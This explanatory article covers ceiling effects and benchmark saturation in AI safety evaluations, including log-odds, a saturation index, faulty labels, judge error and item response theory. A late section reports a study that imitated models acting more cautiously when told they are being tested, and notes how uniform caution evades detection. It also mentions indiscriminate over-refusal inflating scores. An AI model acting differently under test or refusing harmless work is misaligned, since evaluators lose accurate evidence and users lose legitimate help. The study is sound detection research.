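# Ceiling effects in AI safety evaluations: what happens to comparisons when the reference model already scores near the maximum

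## What safety evaluations compare, and what a ceiling is

A ceiling effect is a loss of information at the top of a measuring scale. When many of the people or objects being measured reach the highest value an instrument can record, the results no longer show real differences among them. Psychologists and medical researchers have worked around this problem for decades in intelligence tests and patient questionnaires. It now also affects the tests that developers, government institutes and academic researchers use to judge whether AI models are safe, because recent models score near the maximum on some of them.

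The difficulty is serious because people mostly use these tests to make comparisons. A developer wants to know whether a new model behaves better than the previous one, or whether a round of safety training improved a model's behavior. The reference model is the one the developer compares another model with, often that model's predecessor or a model already judged acceptable. The baseline is the starting score, which is either the reference model's score or a single model's score before an intervention. Headroom is the distance from the baseline to the highest possible score. With a baseline of 98%, headroom is two percentage points, so no successor can show a larger improvement, however much safer it is.

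### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluation gives a model a set of inputs and applies a marking rule to the outputs. Each input, such as a question, prompt or scenario, is called an item. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators often run each item several times. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls each attempt a trial.

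A judge then marks each answer. For multiple-choice items, a few lines of code can compare the model's choice with the key. Open-ended answers require more discretion, so the judge is often a second language model using a rubric, a list of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) to check such automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample. These checks are important because AI judges can be biased. The UK's AI Security Institute points to studies in which AI judges gave higher marks to models of their own family, and some judges also favour longer answers.

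The last step is to average the marks, and the headline figure is usually the proportion of correct outputs across all items. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, separates two meanings of that figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A model that passes all 100 items of a test has a benchmark accuracy of 100%, but may still fail on some similar questions outside the test.

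How evaluators combine trials also affects how close a model's score comes to the maximum. A model that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task passes about 98% of the time if one success in three trials is enough. If all three trials must succeed, it passes 42% of the time, as Anthropic calculates, so only the second rule leaves much headroom.

### Capability tests and behaviour tests

A capability test measures what a model can do. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, describes as a measure of hazardous knowledge. A high score on such a test is the worrying result. Evaluators often take a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given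 harmful capability or behaviour.

A behaviour test measures what a model chooses to do. In a simple version, the evaluator sends several hundred harmful requests and counts the refusals, so a high score is good. *PropensityBench* (2025) is more elaborate and tests whether models acting as agents choose dangerous tools. Its published score counts the bad choices, so a high score is bad, and its analysis subtracts that score from 100 to measure safety. Such reversals are common and don't change the result. A 1% failure rate is the same as a 99% success rate, so scores that crowd near the ceiling on one scale crowd near the floor on the other.

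Tests of capability and tests of behaviour can give quite different results for the same model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which places models in simulated criminal scenarios, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity for excessive harm. Across the models in *PropensityBench*, the correlation between general ability and safety was only about 0.10. A developer therefore cannot infer a model's behaviour from its capability score, or the reverse, and needs scores on both tests to be far enough below the maximum for a difference to show.

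### A scale that stops at 120 kg

A bathroom scale that stops at 120 kg reads 120 for both a person who weighs 125 kg and one who weighs 150 kg, so it cannot show which of them is heavier. If the heavier person drops to 130 kg, the reading stays at 120. If they then drop to 115 kg, the scale shows a loss of 5 kg, although they have lost 35 kg in total.

A safety test with a ceiling produces the same errors. Two models tie even though one is safer, and when scores do change, the real difference may be much larger. Anthropic reports a commercial example. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo had to build a new test to see those gains.

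A test on which a model scores 100% cannot show that a later version has improved, but it can still show that one has become worse. Engineers keep such tests running for this purpose.

Tests also have floors, where differences between low scorers disappear. A bathroom scale, for example, reads zero for both a letter and a paperback. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the practical floor is about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Scores below that carry little information about what a model knows.

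The effective ceiling can also be below 100% if some items are faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Some of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible to reproduce exactly, and an Anthropic researcher also found ambiguous instructions and a marking rule that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had more decimal places. With the faults repaired and a less restrictive software set-up, the model scored 95%. A ceiling is therefore best understood as the highest score that a test can reliably record.

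Discriminative power is a test's ability to give reliably different scores to models that really differ. Tests that are too easy or too hard have little discriminative power. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators of advanced models to look out for "saturated" tests, which no longer separate the high scorers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation formally.

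### The ceiling in psychology and medicine

Psychologists met the problem in intelligence testing. When preschool children take a test meant for adults, many score near the bottom, so the results don't show how the children differ. At the other extreme, a gifted adolescent can get full marks in arithmetic, which shows only that the questions were too easy, not how much harder they could have been.

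Medical researchers commonly flag a ceiling effect in a health questionnaire when more than 15% of respondents get the best possible score. This rule goes back at least to McHorney and Tarlov's *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice* (1995), which reviewed five general health surveys to see whether doctors could use them to follow individual patients. A survey exceeded their standard if it had no ceiling or floor effect, met it if 1% to 15% of respondents scored at an extreme, and failed if more than 15% did.

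On most of the surveys, many people got the best possible score. On the Nottingham Health Profile, between 48% and 78% of people in community studies did so, depending on the part of the questionnaire. On the SF-36, another general survey, the share averaged 23% across the parts among patients in a large study of chronic illness. Floor effects were much rarer. McHorney and Tarlov explained that all five surveys tended to treat health as the absence of limitations, so anyone without a marked limitation got the maximum score.

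A patient survey can't measure improvement from a perfect baseline score, and a patient may appear to function perfectly if the survey covers only severe problems. Both limits apply to AI safety evaluations with little change. Many behaviour tests define safety as the absence of violations, and a model that avoids every flagrant violation will get full marks whether or not it also handles subtle cases well.

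Later studies show how much depends on where one draws the line:

- *Feasibility of 4 patient-reported outcome measures in a registry setting*, a study of 6,000 Danish hip-replacement patients, found a ceiling effect of 45.8% on the EQ-5D index, a short general health measure. That is a failure by any standard.
- On a Danish questionnaire about anti-clotting treatment, only 10.3% of patients gave the maximum of 75 points, which is within the 15% limit. But 43.1% scored above 69, so near the top that the questionnaire could not have detected a later improvement in any one of them, according to *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version*.
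- *Assessment of the Psychometric Properties of the Tampa Scale of Kinesiophobia*, on a questionnaire about fear of movement, used a limit of 20% and counted everyone above a cut-off slightly short of the maximum.

The 15% rule is thus a convention. Its main weakness, as the anti-clotting study shows, is that a scale can leave too little room for higher scores even when few people reach the maximum. The rule also does not transfer directly to AI, because it counts respondents. A medical study has hundreds or thousands of them, but an evaluator of the most advanced models may have fewer than a dozen models to compare.

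### Three comparisons

Safety tests are most often used to compare a new model with a reference model, and these comparisons have some regulatory weight. Under the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can avoid this by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark performance. But two models that score near the ceiling of an easy test will look comparable almost regardless of how they differ.

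Researchers also compare a model with and without an intervention, such as further training, new instructions or a filter on its answers, using the unmodified model as the baseline. With WMDP, the intervention is often unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Success then means a lower score. The score can fall only as far as the floor, so a model that knew little to begin with cannot show much unlearning.

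Large and small models may also have different baselines, which makes their gains hard to compare. Suppose a small model refuses 60% of harmful requests, a large one refuses 97%, and the same safety training halves the failures of both. The small model's refusal rate rises to 80%, a gain of 20 percentage points, and the large model's rises to 98.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. The training would seem to have worked about thirteen times better on the small model if we looked only at percentage points.

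### Log-odds

Statisticians often deal with this by changing the scale. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. For a success rate *p*:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. A success rate of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Lower rates give negative values, and as the rate approaches 100% the log-odds grow without limit.

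| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 999 | 6.91 |

The steps down the table shrink from 40 to 9 to 0.9 percentage points, but they are nearly equal in log-odds, at 2.20, 2.40 and 2.31, because each step multiplies the odds by roughly ten. Log-odds are often the more natural scale for a safety test, because going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten failures, which matters a great deal if millions of people use the model.

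On this scale, the small model in the example above gains 0.98 and the large one 0.71. The gains still differ, but no longer by a factor of thirteen. Which scale is fairer for comparing them depends on what one believes the training does. Log-odds also appear in statistical models of test results. The slides *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* use them to compare language models on graded answers, and NIST recommends a broader family of these statistical models, which jointly estimate each AI system's underlying ability and each question's difficulty.

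Changing the scale to log-odds does not add information that the test didn't collect. On a test of 200 items, a model that fails two has log-odds of 4.60 and a model that fails one has 5.29. A single item, which the judge may have scored wrongly, therefore changes the log-odds by about as much as the large model's entire gain from training. For a model that passes all 200, the formula divides by zero, so the log-odds have no finite value.

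## When a benchmark counts as saturated

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also close to the highest score achievable in practice. They don't use the common informal cut-offs, which are a score of around 90% or 95%, or matching human performance. Their definition applies to a particular group of models at a particular time, so a benchmark can become saturated without anyone changing a question.

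If the best models are tied well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or faulty to show their differences. Better models can end stagnation without any change to the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where scores plateaued until model design advanced. A saturated benchmark leaves no room for higher scores, so evaluators have to extend or replace it.

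Saturation is different from human-level performance. Researchers often have no reliable human scores for comparison, and two models can both beat people while one is still clearly better than the other. Saturation describes only the scores on one set of items, so it doesn't establish mastery, which means performing a task reliably wherever it comes up.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1, which they calculate from public leaderboards. They first take the gap between the highest score, *s*₁, and the fifth highest, *s*₅. Using fewer models would make the result unstable, and using more would mix the latest models with outdated ones.

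The gap means little without an estimate of the noise. A score is an average over a limited number of items, and a different sample of items would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation:

SE(*s*) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n*eff )

Here *n*eff is the effective number of items. In the textbook formula it is *n*, the number of items in the test. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of *n* instead, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. They do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the textbook formula, the largest benchmarks would have standard errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

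The remaining steps combine the two standard errors, divide the gap by the result, and convert the ratio into the index:

SE(gap) = √( SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)² )

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE(gap)

index = exp(−*R*²)

If the five models are exactly tied, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. The paper labels values below 0.01 "very low", values up to 0.3 "low", up to 0.7 "moderate", up to 0.9 "high", and above that "very high".

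Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 99% and the fifth-best scores 97%. With 20 effective items, the standard error of the gap is √((0.0099 + 0.0291) / 20), or about 4.4 percentage points. The gap is 2 points, so *R* is 0.45 and the index is 0.81, which is "high". With the same scores but all 400 items counted in full, the standard error drops to about 1 point, *R* rises to 2.03 and the index is 0.02, which is "low".

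This sensitivity shows up in the real data. When the authors changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of their benchmarks, 11 out of 60, stayed in the same bin. But the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.92, so the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The five cases that the authors work through show how both can be true. The last column applies the same formula with every item counted:

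| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Counting every item multiplies *R*² by the square root of *n*. All the values fall, and most move into a different bin, but their order stays the same.

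Using the square root of the number of items seems too pessimistic for large tests when the question is whether models can be separated statistically. By the usual 95% standard, two scores differ reliably if *R* is above 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the published *R* is 1.23, so the top five models would count as tied despite an 11-point gap on 2,500 items. Yet the authors say this benchmark discriminates strongly. With every item counted, *R* is about 8.7.

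The textbook formula has the opposite fault, because it ignores differences in prompts, software and scoring between leaderboard entries, and adding test items does not remove that noise. The bins are therefore best treated as rough labels, and the ranking is more dependable.

The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the top. LiveBench gets the highest value in the table although its best models score only about 79%, and the authors describe it as stagnating. The formula is more likely to give a high value in the middle of the scale, where standard errors are largest. In the 400-item example, scores of 51% and 49% would give an index of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for 99% and 97%. A high index can therefore mean either saturation or stagnation, and the raw scores are needed to tell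 which.

### The 60-benchmark study

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, and required those from the reports to appear in at least five. They then added others from highly cited papers and from searches for underrepresented types, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded the age, size, format and other properties of the final 60 benchmarks.

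Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated comes from the count of 29. That count depends on the square root, since counting every item can only lower the index, and it includes stagnating benchmarks such as LiveBench. Few of the 60 are safety tests. The clearest example is AIR-Bench, which takes its risk categories from regulations and policies. The study is therefore good evidence that popular capability tests often stop separating the best models, but it provides little direct evidence about behavior tests.

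The authors identify age and size as the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the evidence on age is weaker than this suggests. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the difference was not statistically significant. Age did stand out in a regression that included many properties, but the regression covered only 60 benchmarks. The comparison is also between different benchmarks at one moment, and doesn't follow each benchmark as it ages. The authors plausibly suggest that developers gradually optimize their models for a fixed test, but acknowledge that their data cannot identify the cause.

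*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that there is less reason to treat small differences as real when scores are bunched together, and that no single raw score marks saturation on every test.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the index's formula includes test size. If the 400-item test in the example had 40,000 items and the same scores, its index would drop from 0.81 to 0.13. Using more items is still good advice because a larger sample measures small differences more precisely, but items that nearly every model passes add little.

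Keeping test questions private seemed to make no difference to saturation. The study's slides list the protective effect of private test sets as a refuted myth, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%. A sample this small could easily miss a large protective effect.

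Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. Several expert benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the best models after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which accounts for some of the difference, but the authors report lower saturation for expert benchmarks at comparable ages too. This finding is therefore more credible than the one on privacy, though it remains a correlation. Age also explains the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones.

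### Why the true ceiling may lie below 100%

Faulty items can lower a test's effective ceiling, as they did on CORE-Bench. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong answer labels to three recurring sources: mechanical labeling rules that mark the wrong answer as correct, mistakes inherited from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured how much these faults affect scores. They gave several leading models the questions from 15 older benchmarks, most of which the field regarded as saturated. A researcher inspected each question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. The team then corrected wrong keys, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and rescored the models.

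Cleaning up faulty items in SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K, which has somewhat harder school problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. Most of the apparent failures on SVAMP, and about half on GSM8K, came from faults in the test. The rest were real failures that the faulty items had obscured. On the cleaned GSM8K, the best models of early 2025 made 1 error in 274 questions, and the weakest made 19.

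Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. An evaluator who had dismissed the last few percent as label noise would have missed this pattern.

The method finds only some of the faults, because nobody inspected a question if every model's answer matched the key. It also showed that faulty questions don't set a hard limit on scores. On GSM8K and SVAMP, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rates reported for leading models, so those models must have matched the key on some faulty questions. An ambiguous question may happen to suggest the expected reading, or the answer may have been in a model's training data.

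Faulty problems can also lower the maximum achievable score on harder benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 problems from a 500-problem test of software repair, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems), including tests so narrow that they reject correct solutions. If a model could not pass any of these fairly, the ceiling of the whole test would be about 84%, and scores that levelled off there would look like stagnation even though the test was saturated.

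OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test, are broken. The company warns that such flaws can distort safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Faulty items can also lower scores that are far below the maximum. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, approving 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Models typically scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected test. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer had changed. Many of the items that weren't approved as they stood had faults only in the explanation of the answer, which isn't scored, so the 668 approved items don't imply a ceiling of 27%.

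Close to the ceiling, a few wrong labels can decide which model ranks first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers tests of identifying a word's meaning in context, warns of this for systems within a point of each other. For example, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared how well two AI judges, JEV and GPT-6, marked 240 answers as supported or unsupported by evidence. On the original labels, JEV led by 87.5% to 86.7%. After human reviewers corrected 28 labels, GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8%. Both judges gained from 24 of the corrections. The other four caused the reversal, because JEV had agreed with the wrong labels and GPT-6 had not. The corrected difference, four errors against ten, is still too small to establish which judge is better, but the original near-tie was not evidence that they were equal.

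#### Errors by the judge

Even if every item is sound, an AI judge that sometimes rejects good answers will lower the ceiling. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the score that one should expect:

expected score = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) × *θ* + (1 − *q*₀)

Here *θ* is the true share of correct answers, *q*₁ is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and *q*₀ is the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. For a perfect model, *θ* is 1 and the formula reduces to *q*₁. With a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is always wrong scores 30%, so the whole scale spans only 60 points. An improvement in true accuracy from 95% to 99% would raise the measured score from 87.0% to 89.4%.

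Evaluators can reverse the formula to recover *θ*, but first they need people to mark a sample of answers to estimate the judge's error rates. Those estimates are uncertain too. In one example from the paper, it takes about 200 human-marked answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. An interval that wide is of little use if the reference model has only 3 points of headroom.

Judges can also make scores too high. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects answers about culture, human reviewers checked 500 responses that an automatic judge had marked as refusals and found that 136 contained a substantive answer. The judge was a small model and the questions did not involve harmful requests, so the error rate may not apply to safety tests. But if a safety test counts refusals as successes, mistakes of this kind will raise an unsafe model's score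 towards the ceiling.

#### Tasks without a determinate answer

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that some tasks have a ceiling below 100%, however good the model and the marking are. For example, the best response to a creative writing prompt depends partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't contain. Majumdar defines the ceiling as the fraction of uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. This fraction is 1 for arithmetic and lower for creative writing.

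As evidence, Majumdar applies the saturation index to different kinds of task. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all have top scores near 100%, while most writing benchmarks have high saturation and top scores well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but ordinary stagnation could also explain it, and the index tends to be high for middling scores anyway. The theoretical point is more persuasive than the data, and it probably applies to behavior tests as well, since reasonable people disagree about whether a model should answer some borderline requests.

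### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark is well designed and measures a clearly defined ability, then top models whose scores converge near its ceiling have probably mastered the task. Such mastery would be welcome on a behavior test but a warning on a test of dangerous knowledge.

The argument depends on the benchmark being valid and thorough enough to expose important weaknesses. If it contains only easy cases, or if noise hides the differences between models, a cluster of high scores shows only that the test can't distinguish the models. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

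That condition is often unmet or unverified. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 40 had documented quality problems, such as wrong labels or test questions that had leaked into training data. Many researchers considered GSM8K solved at about 95%, until a cleaned version showed that models still failed some questions.

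## Why test items that nearly every model passes carry little information

The saturation index describes a benchmark as a whole, but its items contribute unequally. If every recent model passes 950 of a test's 1,000 items, those 950 raise every score by the same amount, and only the other 50 can distinguish the models. Item response theory is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much each item contributes. Large educational testing programs use it to build and score exams, and in 2026 two research groups applied it to AI safety benchmarks.

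### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory assumes that each test-taker has an ability, a number that researchers can only estimate from the answers. Ability means whatever the test measures. On a test of harmful requests, it is the tendency to respond safely, so a model with high ability rarely complies. The main assumption is that nothing about the test-taker other than ability affects the chance of passing an item (Livingston, 2020, *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*). Many real tests violate this assumption but come close enough for the method to work.

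An item's difficulty is the ability level at which a model has a 50% chance of passing it. Its discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that level. Strong and weak models pass an item with low discrimination at similar rates.

The two-parameter logistic model turns these numbers into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *P* is the chance of passing, *θ* (theta) is the model's ability, *a* is the item's discrimination and *b* is its difficulty. In log-odds, the formula is simpler:

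ln( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

Ability, like log-odds, therefore has no upper limit. If *a* is 1, a model passes an item 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, 95% of the time at three units above, and 99% of the time at 4.6 units above.

### How much information an item gives

An item tells us more about a model's ability if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of passing. That sensitivity is the slope of the curve, which for the two-parameter model is *aP*(1 − *P*). Chance also affects each result, since a model that usually passes will sometimes fail, and the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is *P*(1 − *P*). Fisher information, the standard measure, divides the square of the slope by the variance:

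information = [*aP*(1 − *P*)]² / [*P*(1 − *P*)] = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

Information is highest when the chance of passing is 50%, where it equals *a*²/4. At 99% it is 0.0099*a*², about one twenty-fifth as much. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. This determines how many items an evaluator needs:

| Chance of passing each item | Information per item (*a* = 1) | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
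|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

Higher discrimination can compensate for a high pass rate, because an item's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination. An item with a 99% pass rate would need about five times the discrimination of an item with a 50% pass rate to be equally informative.

An easy item gives little information, and most of it comes from rare failures. If a model has a 99% chance of passing an item, a pass barely moves its ability estimate, while a failure pulls the estimate about 99 times as hard. Easy items are therefore still useful for catching a model that has become worse. They are also informative about weak models, because the chance of passing depends on both the item and the model.

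### Two studies of safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of six safety benchmarks. They used published results from HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, for four of the benchmarks and tested 29 models themselves on the other two. Where an AI judge had graded the answers, they counted an answer as safe only if it got the top rating.

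Estimated ability ranked the models in almost the same order as the ordinary safety score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial prompts that people wrote to elicit harmful answers, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, which consists of direct harmful requests, 19 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and their estimated abilities also varied widely. But no model scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench or the biology part of WMDP.

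Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks that covered refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, and giving truthful answers. They dropped 188 of the original 5,255 items, which either had no valid answers or had the same result for every model. If every model passes an item, the data can't show how easy it is, and its estimated difficulty drifts towards minus infinity.

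Removing such items saves money without affecting how the tested models compare. But the same rule also removes any item that every model fails, and a better successor could show an improvement on those. An evaluator who expects to reuse a test should keep the items that every model fails, after checking that they aren't faulty.

Both studies had few test-takers by the standards of educational testing. Livingston puts the minimum for the two-parameter model at about 250 responses per item, while Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark. To test how well item estimates hold up, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked them in the other. On HarmBench, these items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination, or 76% with added statistical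 assumptions that rule out extreme values. Estimates for individual items are therefore rough in studies of this size, even with those assumptions.

#### Three factors instead of one "safety"

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked whether the eight benchmarks measure the same thing. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations. This part of the study used the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variation among models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that went together:

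- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, all of which reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, sits at the opposite end of the same scale.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. It was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC. It had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

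Some statistical criteria favored two factors instead of three, and the researchers regard "at least two" as the robust finding. They also caution that the factor names summarize patterns in the data and that nobody has validated them as real traits.

Even two factors are enough to make a single safety average misleading. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will score higher on HarmBench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average may still rise because more of the benchmarks reward refusal. A perfect refusal score could therefore come from good judgment about harm or from indiscriminate caution, and the refusal test alone doesn't show which.

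#### Checking for behavior that changes under test

Researchers can also use the fitted model to detect unusual patterns of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated a model that behaves differently during tests by telling some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. They then flagged runs whose passes and failures were improbable given the model's estimated ability, such as when a model failed easy items but passed hard ones.

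With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, this check caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with caution on every item, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing the estimate with the same model's earlier ability caught 84% of those runs. Both checks probably work less well near the ceiling, where a model has too few failures to show a clear pattern and its score has little room to rise. The experiment used instructions, and a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch.

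### Adaptive testing

Since an item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it, an evaluator can save money by choosing items to suit each model. Educational testers call this computerized adaptive testing. It requires a pool of items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known from earlier models, and then works as follows:

1. Assume a starting ability for the new model, usually the average of the scale.
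2. Find the unused item that gives the most information at the current estimate, and run it.
3. Mark the answer and re-estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far. A pass raises the estimate, which usually leads to a harder item next, and a failure lowers it.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set number of items or the standard error falls below a chosen limit.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) chooses at random from the five most informative items, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on one type of question. Each test uses at least 30 items and at most 500.

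Spagliardi and colleagues adapted a version called Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, had developed for capability tests. To measure the savings, they ranked held-out models by the adaptive test and by the full benchmark, and looked for the number of items at which the rank correlation reached 0.90. The table gives that number, and the correlation for the same number of items picked at random:

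| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

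The savings run from 80% on SimpleSafetyTests to 99.9% on AIR-Bench. On HarmBench, random selection worked just as well. On SafetyBench, the adaptive method never reached the target in the range tested, while random selection reached it with about 556 items. Spagliardi and colleagues expected the largest gains where a few items have much higher discrimination than the rest, but this only partly explained the results.

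They also tested fixed subsets, which give every model the same informative items. These were somewhat less accurate at small sizes but cut the number of items needed by 80% to 99.8% on the benchmarks where selection helped. A fixed subset is also easier to reuse and makes models simpler to compare.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive testing cut the number of items by 97% to 99% on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. About ten adaptive items estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when each answer is expensive, for example because a person has to grade it.

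These figures don't show how well a short test separates the best models. Spagliardi and colleagues calculated each correlation over ten held-out models chosen at random, so a high value can come largely from telling weak models from strong ones. They also compared the short test's ranking with the full benchmark's, so a short test that matches it perfectly will reproduce its ties at the top.

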